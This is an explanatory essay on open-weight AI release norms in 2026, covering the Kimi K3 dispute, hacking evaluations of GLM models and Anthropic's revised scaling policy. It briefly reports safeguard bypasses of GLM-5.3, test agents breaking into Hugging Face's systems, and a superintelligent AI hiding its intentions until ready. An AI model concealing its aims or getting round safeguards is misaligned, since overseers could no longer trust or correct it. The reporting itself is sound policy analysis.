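By 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much to use. Mozilla also found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about sixtyfold in 45 months. A company whose model ranks below free ones can charge little more than the cost of running it, so it loses few sales by releasing the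 model openly and may gain a good deal of attention. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than every Western open model except Muse Spark Open and one other new American model. He also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and quality.

The companies with the most capable models have the least commercial reason to release them openly, which is mildly reassuring. But Mozilla cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. A trailing company that releases its model is therefore giving away something close to what the leaders were selling a few months earlier.

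Bostrom worried mainly about such short leads. He thought openness might make the competition closer just as developers approached very advanced AI, so that no developer could spend time on safety precautions and still win. Zuckerberg's essay shows how a company reasons when leads are short. He wrote that any policy delaying American models "even by a month" could let foreign ones race ahead, though he accepted that a longer lead might leave time to deal with new risks.

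Bostrom also distinguished between a rule that forces every developer to be open and one company's decision to be more open than its commercial interests require. A general rule could discourage investment by taking away everyone's profits. One company's decision is less likely to discourage investment, although he cited an economic model in which free products drive out so much paid innovation that progress slows. Llama did not visibly have that effect, since Meta's rivals kept building and selling better models.

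#### Licences that keep some of the money

A company can also release weights without giving up all the revenue. Lambert explained that a business deploying Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement with Meta if its total revenue exceeds $20 million a month. Others can use the model free, but they must follow Meta's acceptable use rules and display "Built with Muse" on their products. Lambert expected many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Large hosting companies are easier to identify and have more to lose in court, so Meta may still collect from its most important customers.

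The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers can safely train on them. This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's essay, which defended distillation on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

### How much would disapproval have to cost?

A simple inequality shows when a norm of restraint could change a company's decision. Let *G* be what the company gains from release through complements, outside improvements, recruits and attention. Let *L* be the sales it loses because people can get the model free, and let *s* be what community disapproval costs it. The company releases if

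*G* − *L* > *s*

Suppose that *G* is $1 billion for every company. The figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the business.

| Company and model | Lost sales *L* | *G* − *L* | Disapproval needed to prevent release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells access to a leading model | $10 billion | −$9 billion | None |
| Sells access, but the model is now outdated | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | At least $0.6 billion |
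| Sells advertising, not access | $0 | $1 billion | At least $1 billion |

The company selling access to a leading model would keep it closed even if there were no norm against release, so its restraint isn't evidence of a norm. The advertising company would release its model unless disapproval cost it at least $1 billion, which is about what Meta takes in from advertising every day and a half.

Researchers can impose such a cost mainly by refusing to work for the company. If 200 of them each demanded an extra $1 million to stay, the company would pay $200 million, a fifth of what it gains from release. Cancelling the gain would take 1,000 such researchers. But plenty of researchers admire companies that release their models. If release attracts more recruits than it repels, *s* is negative and the community's reaction gives the company another reason to release.

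A norm also has to outlast the company's commercial reason for secrecy. While the model leads the market, the prospect of lost sales is enough to keep the weights private. When the model falls behind, *L* shrinks and disapproval has to prevent release. But by then critics have a weaker case, because people can already download something similar. Meta's decisions in October 2026 to keep Muse Wonder private and release an older model fit this pattern. Meta was also selling access by then, so its *L* was no longer zero.

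Disapproval from rival labs is especially easy to ignore. OpenAI and Anthropic earn more if nobody offers a good free alternative, so developers can easily dismiss their objections to open weights as self-interest, even though the labs may be right about the danger.

The inequality leaves out personal conviction, which can matter a great deal when one person runs a company. Zuckerberg may value wide distribution for its own sake, and would then release some models at a loss. A chief executive who feared a catastrophe might withhold a model even if releasing it would be profitable. Persuading a few such people that a release would be dangerous may be more practical than making the release cost them a billion dollars.

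### OpenAI's and Nvidia's open models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private. Customers who needed OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it, so the company probably lost few sales. This puts gpt-oss in the table's second row, although OpenAI made a new model for open release instead of waiting for an old one to lose its value.

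After the release, other developers could cite OpenAI, the lab that started the debate about publication norms, as an example of open release. The release did not necessarily contradict OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, since the lab had not objected to open weights in general.

Nvidia, the chip maker in the $100 example, has an even stronger commercial reason to give models away, because its chips train and run most AI systems. Any free model can create demand for Nvidia's hardware, even if another company built it or better models exist. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models with much of their training data, which Meta does not do with its Muse models. Lambert uses Nemotron as his main example of a model partway between open weights and fully open source.

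Nvidia doesn't capture all the benefit of open models, since people can run them on other companies' chips. Meta prepared Muse Spark Open for hardware from AMD, Apple and Intel as well, and advertised that two of Apple's desktop computers could hold the model. But Nvidia loses almost nothing by releasing a model, because selling access to models is not its main business. AI researchers would also find it hard to boycott Nvidia, since most of them need its chips for their work.

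## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

Meta and Nvidia give models away because it helps the rest of their business, but in mid-2026 the strongest open models came from China. In July one of them came close enough to the best American models that officials in Washington considered restricting it. More than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic refused to sign.

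### Two weeks in July

On 16 July Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled a language model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Moonshot said K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight language model so far. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 had narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models just as businesses were questioning what they paid Anthropic and OpenAI. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* linked the launch to a 1.4% fall in the Nasdaq index that Friday, though technology shares were already falling.

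US officials had already looked for ways short of an outright ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, such as limits on government purchasing and warnings about cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off any American user without a government licence.

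The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies signed it. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. EleutherAI was among them, as was AI21 Labs, which in 2019 had released no model larger than those other labs had already released.

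Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as promised. It also released a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training software (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). From then on, the US government could limit who used K3 in America but could not withdraw it. On the same day, Anthropic explained why it had refused to sign.

### The letter's claims and Anthropic's reply

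Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter. In the reply Anthropic published, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

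Amodei and the signatories differed on four matters.

| Issue | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Outsiders can examine open models, find flaws and build protections | Developers can hardly limit or monitor use, and can't withdraw the weights |
| Attackers and defenders | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Broad access may well help attackers more, especially in biology |
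| Distillation | It is a normal technique, and targeted laws and contracts can deal with abuses | Governments should stop it where it happens on an industrial scale |
| Testing | Protections should respond to real and demonstrated harms | Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release |

The signatories supported their view of safeguards by comparing open models with open-source software, which is often secure because so many people look for its flaws. The comparison is imperfect because software users install fixes to protect themselves, whereas a person misusing a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one. Outsiders' research can still improve the next model, and Amodei himself mentioned promising work on training open models in ways that make them safer.

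The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof on testing. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. If so, waiting for a demonstrated harm means accepting at least one harmful model that nobody can recall, so Amodei has the stronger argument. But he did not say what test result should stop a release, or who would decide. He also admitted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. He thought this might be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them. Without such an agreement, mandatory American tests would have held back American open models but not K3.

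#### Distillation

Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States and use AI to gain lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. He worried about this whether or not the government published its models, since a model trained in secret for its army might be the most dangerous of all. He therefore wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models on a large scale, because distillation lets them build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.

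Evidence that particular Chinese models depend on distillation is patchy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported a suggestion by the security company Graphistry that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Z.ai did not respond. A White House memorandum in April had claimed that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the hacking ability of an earlier Z.ai model as a counterexample.

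In October, without waiting for the government, Anthropic announced measures to stop users from extracting its models' reasoning, including a system that detects bulk copying, smaller quotas for suspicious accounts, and bans. The company said these had reduced the reasoning that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, but acknowledged that they also cost it revenue and might inconvenience honest customers. These measures are examples of what Shevlane called reproduction controls, which only a company that keeps its weights private can use.

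### When publication helps defenders

Before he developed his theory of structured access, Shevlane worked on the question of attackers and defenders with Allan Dafoe, also at Oxford. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), they noted that people who defended publication during the GPT-2 dispute relied on lessons from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps people repair it. They asked whether this lesson carries over to AI.

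On their account, publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and could not easily have obtained it another way. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Publication helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge, if publishing it leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

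Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and many computers install the repair automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some biological viruses are harder still to defend against because no vaccine exists. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security.

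In 2026 the question was about AI models that find software flaws, so the old lesson applies better than it did to GPT-2, where the concern was fake news. It still doesn't apply perfectly, because a published model can keep finding new flaws, whereas publishing a flaw reveals only one. Organisations that are slow to install repairs stay exposed to every flaw the model finds.

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. By Anthropic's count, these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open model adds little for companies in such a scheme but helps everyone else a good deal. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The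 Decoder.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports Amodei on biology. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years.

Supporters of release often argue that somebody else would soon publish an equivalent anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should leave this out of the decision and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Asking this avoids the circular reasoning that weakened EleutherAI's case. It is a sensible question for people trying to establish a norm, but it is less useful to a government or company that knows part of the field will publish regardless of its decision.

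### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models lag behind closed ones, defenders can use the delay to find and repair flaws. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, which ranged from those suitable for someone with a technical background to those suitable for an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier.

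AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Open models therefore trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

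AISI trusted the network result less because it had only a few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. It also thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The estimate covers hacking only. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, likewise found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking, but compared the model's overall ability with that of one released six months earlier.

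Open models were also cheaper. A full run on AISI's network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with either Anthropic model.

K3 had limited hacking ability. In July, American and British government testers ran it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing on the target, and K3 did not manage this in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Restricting K3 in July because of its hacking ability would have been hard to justify, but within weeks Z.ai had announced a model that was considerably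 better at hacking.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws by practising in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company said the model was so good at this that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first.

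Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find a previously unknown flaw in a web browser and tested the resulting attack in an isolated environment.

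Fasano and colleagues then tried simple ways to bypass the model's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers judged that Z.ai had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit from the model too.

Anthropic sells a competing product, so it matters that others found much the same. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 never refused a task and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese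 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the closed models of April, but newer closed models had overtaken those by the autumn.

The comparison of safeguards is less informative. As CAISI pointed out in its report on GLM-5.2, users who run an open model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however robust. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse as reliably as Claude, that training would have stopped only people who lacked the skill or patience to retrain the model.

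Z.ai had more or less admitted this in August. It described three layers of protection: screening requests before they reach the model, checking the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and training the model itself to refuse. It said only the last would still work after it published the weights. The company argued for release because defenders need such tools too. It launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses, and by mid-September it counted 100 security firms that had built its GLM models into their products. That is good evidence of demand from defenders, but it can't show whether attackers gained more.

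### The argument about concentrated power

Many supporters of open weights care less about hacking than about who will control AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought the clearest argument for open models was that they keep power from concentrating in a few hands, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The signatories of the July letter warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure" that can fail in ways outsiders can't see. If people come to depend on AI for their work, medical advice and legal disputes, whoever can change or withdraw the model has power over all of these.

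They had two examples from that summer. In June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after a disagreement about a security flaw. The models went offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, and customers lost access through no fault of their own. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the restriction. In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest frontier models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

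Neither a government nor a developer can do this to someone who has a copy of the weights. Structured access can't offer the same protection, because it depends on someone running the service. Amodei's mandatory tests could make the problem worse, since officials who can stop an unsafe release might also stop one they dislike for other reasons.

However, open weights protect people less than the argument suggests. K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will rent it from a hosting company. Willison found seven companies offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter as soon as the weights were out, mostly at Moonshot's own price. That is still better than having one supplier, since no single host can withdraw the model from everybody. But having the weights does not enable someone to build the next model. A company or state with far more computing power stays ahead, and everyone else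 gets what that company or state was using some months earlier.

These limits weaken the case but don't remove it. Concentrated power could cause harm as bad and as hard to reverse as misuse could, and tests of hacking ability can't measure that risk. Anyone who wants a norm against open release needs some way to address that risk, such as independent bodies that decide who gets access to closed models.

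### What Washington decided

The Trump administration did not ban Chinese open models. On 4 August the White House showed the main AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Testing would be voluntary and cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The framework excluded American open-weight models, though officials might review them later if one of them represented a breakthrough, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, 新华网. Amodei had asked for mandatory tests of both open and closed models.

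Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation either. Members of Congress were working on narrower measures. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to avoid models from ten named Chinese companies and any model substantially derived from theirs through further training or distillation. Neither was law in October. An American company that builds on K3 could therefore lose government customers even though using K3 is legal.

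In November the administration issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rules are close to the first measure on Amodei's list. They also apply before a model exists, when export controls are most likely to work. As of early December, there is no known ban on American businesses downloading and using Chinese open models.

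### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

By June 2026 at least seven Chinese companies were releasing strong models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI. They share some of Meta's business reasons for releasing weights and have a few of their own.

Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not, using their own machines. Moonshot did not give up all the income from this, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with it once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so the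 controls may strengthen this reason for releasing weights while slowing training.

Open weights also help Chinese companies win foreign customers. A bank in Germany might hesitate to send its data to a server in Beijing, but it can run a Chinese model on its own servers. Open models are cheaper to use and easier to adapt than closed ones, and they look more attractive each time the US government interferes with access to a closed model.

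Most sanctions available to Western researchers don't affect Z.ai or Moonshot, which can recruit in China and don't need a conference's permission to post weights on Hugging Face. Much of the criticism comes from American companies that would earn more if Chinese models disappeared. Western buyers have more influence, but they like open weights. Governments can restrict access to chips and limit their own purchases, and Anthropic can make its models harder to copy, without changing anyone's mind in Beijing about what is acceptable.

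Still, Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that some expectations about release do spread to Chinese labs. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's promise to expand access "through a consistent and responsible process" echoed Anthropic's language about Project Glasswing. Z.ai adopted the form of a staged release, with a warning, trusted partners and a pause. But two weeks gives defenders very little time to repair anything, and the company never suggested that it might keep the weights private.

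### Should safety groups fight open weights?

In August the blogger Scott Alexander, who shares many common fears about advanced AI, argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people with such fears should stay out of the dispute. He thought most AI safety organisations were already quietly neutral, and he knew of none that had made open weights the main focus of its campaigning.

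Alexander bases his argument on the view that, in politics, people refuse to make even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, then react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once one has begun. He concludes that campaigners should use their influence in advance only on dangers where waiting for the first sign would be fatal. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is such a danger, because an AI that clever would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking is different because, if criminals use an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, the government will act long before the internet collapses.

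Alexander was less comfortable about biological weapons but applied the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a group or individual has killed nobody. He expected AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times more effective, so a minor AI-assisted attack should come first and alarm everyone. He also argued that the supporters of open weights are numerous and sincere, and that safety groups that fought them now would lose and have no influence left for anything else. He thought the supporters might be right that open weights keep people free, and that they deserved a chance to show it.

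Alexander himself named the main weakness, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be no minor attack to serve as a warning. In a hypothetical case where AI's effect doubled every two months, it would take nine doublings, or 18 months, to go from making attacks twice as effective to making them about a thousand times as effective. If attempts came at random about once a year, there would be a 22% chance of none in that time. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and the higher frequency would lower that chance. But an attack would serve as a warning about AI only if people noticed that the attacker had used it.

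Another objection is that a ban after the first attack can't recall the models that people already have. Alexander's plan works only if those models are still fairly weak when the government acts. He relied on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, so that dangers would appear in them first and they could help people prepare. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months for hacking, and it had shrunk since 2025.

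*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, had reached a similar conclusion from a much grimmer estimate. Its author guessed that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year, averaged across possible outcomes. Most of that came from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. The author still thought such releases probably did more good than harm, because they help outside researchers work on safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the author put at roughly 30%. The post advised safety groups to hold companies to their own safety policies rather than campaign against these releases.

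One reader questioned the benefits, having found hardly any safety research that used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is right, companies could give safety researchers most of what they need without publishing their most capable models. Another reader worried that a country like North Korea, which probably couldn't build a frontier model, might retrain a released one for its own purposes. A third wanted some people to say in advance that such releases were a terrible idea, so that they would have credibility after something went wrong.

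The 2025 post also considered the argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019, that researchers should make a habit of holding back before it really matters. Its author was not convinced, because this would mean big fights over releases that may do no net harm, for the sake of a precedent of doubtful value. This is a reasonable judgment about political effort, but it makes a norm harder to establish. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only if they believe others expect them to. If the people most worried about open release say little against it, developers will conclude that hardly anyone minds.

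### What it cost to sign, and what it cost to refuse

Signing the July letter committed companies to very little. OpenAI and Google continued to keep the weights of their best models private. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Three weeks after OpenAI signed, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Signatories of the 2018 boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence* also committed to little, since few of them needed the journal they promised to avoid.

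Under the norm that held in 2026, companies could therefore keep their own models closed, but the industry expected them not to support restrictions on anyone else's. Google and OpenAI signed only after they saw how many others had joined, which fits this norm. They may also have had a simpler motive, since both release some open models and would not want the government to restrict them.

Anthropic's refusal mainly lost it goodwill. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, although OpenAI and Google also depend on selling access to closed models. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's isolation came from the letter, because the company was involved in several disputes, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it in February over limits on military use of Claude. It was not isolated on every issue. On 28 July, employees of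 rival labs joined its staff in a separate statement about the pace of AI development.

There is no sign that refusing cost Anthropic much money. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and Axios reported that business customers were still paying premium prices for its models. A company with weaker products, or one that sold mostly to the signatories, would have taken a bigger risk.

Even so, Amodei began his reply by denying that Anthropic had ever wanted a ban. When Alexander looked for the leader of the campaign against open weights, he wrote that "nobody's admitted to it".

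## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the 2026 call to slow down together

The dispute over Kimi K3 was about which models companies should release, but AI companies have also argued about how fast to build them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if it could not make its next models safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 because it thought stopping alone might make the world less safe. That July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

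### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

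Anthropic was offering to give up more than OpenAI had with GPT-2, since OpenAI kept training larger models while it withheld that one. Anthropic was also offering to give up more than it had in 2022, when it delayed the first Claude.

However, the promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, note that under the original policy Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The 2024 version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Many people still took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

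OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's policy within months, and Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such frameworks. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 never had that much influence. But a company can easily publish a framework, and no company had yet had to stop work because of one.

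### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said the old version had succeeded in some ways. It had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost.

But dangerous capabilities had turned out to be hard to recognise. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company had hoped to use clear evidence of danger to persuade other developers and governments to act, but it never had that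 evidence.

Anthropic had also hoped governments would step in by the time the strictest safeguards became necessary, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth instead. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

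Anthropic's main argument for giving up the pledge, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had been tested, acknowledging that this situation had not yet arisen.

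Like EleutherAI's case for releasing its models, this argument is somewhat circular, because every developer that accepts it gives the others a reason to keep going. Anthropic at least tried to address the problem by saying when it would hold back if others did.

#### What version 3.0 requires

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its ASL-3 safeguards as an unconditional commitment. It turned two other requirements into recommendations for the industry: stronger protection against theft by governments, and a strong argument that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe.

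The company also took on a new duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them, though it does not treat them as hard commitments.

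#### GovAI's analysis and the loss of trust

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the pledge and pause, falling behind its rivals; keep the pledge but use the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models; or drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so might force it to stop.

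They pointed out that Anthropic's starting point had changed. Under the old rules, it began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new rules, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two sets of rules might lead to the same safeguards if every company knew what the others were doing. But a company is usually unsure about its competitors, and then it keeps the safeguards it started with.

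Others complained that Anthropic had let people believe a conditional promise was firm, and they trusted its new commitments less as a result. Semafor quoted a board member who defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, so the phrase accurately describes what was lost.

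Williams and Freund are probably right that a company shouldn't keep a promise it expects to break. But the old pledge would have drawn public attention to a dangerous model. If Anthropic had released one despite the pledge, the scandal might have brought in regulators, and if it had paused, everyone would have known that it took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead would draw less attention. Williams and Freund conceded this and added that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself. They also thought that a company that blamed a collective action problem ought to campaign harder for regulation.

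### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's behaviour depends on what other developers do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
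| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument about its own | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promise about competitors with strong safeguards comes close to Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, because Anthropic will follow the rule on condition that others do. This condition is demanding. If five competitors were close to such a model and each had an independent 90% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five could make it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Anthropic also wants strong evidence of what competitors are doing, which they rarely offer.

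The table doesn't cover the case that first worried Anthropic, in which a close competitor has poor safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic did not promise to delay in that case. In April, it added in version 3.1 that it might pause in other circumstances, and called the change mostly a clarification. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the table doesn't cover. Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking that commitment.

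Later versions also changed the definition of "highly capable", which determines when the two promises to delay apply. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July the threshold was either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automated research. Anthropic would not count AI tools that only kept a slowing field moving at its old speed, however much the field depended on them. The company admitted that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

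Outside supervision improved a little over the same months. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. In July, though, Anthropic stopped showing fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. It wanted to protect sensitive information as the company grew, but fewer people can now notice if a public version is misleading.

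### When does it pay to hold back?

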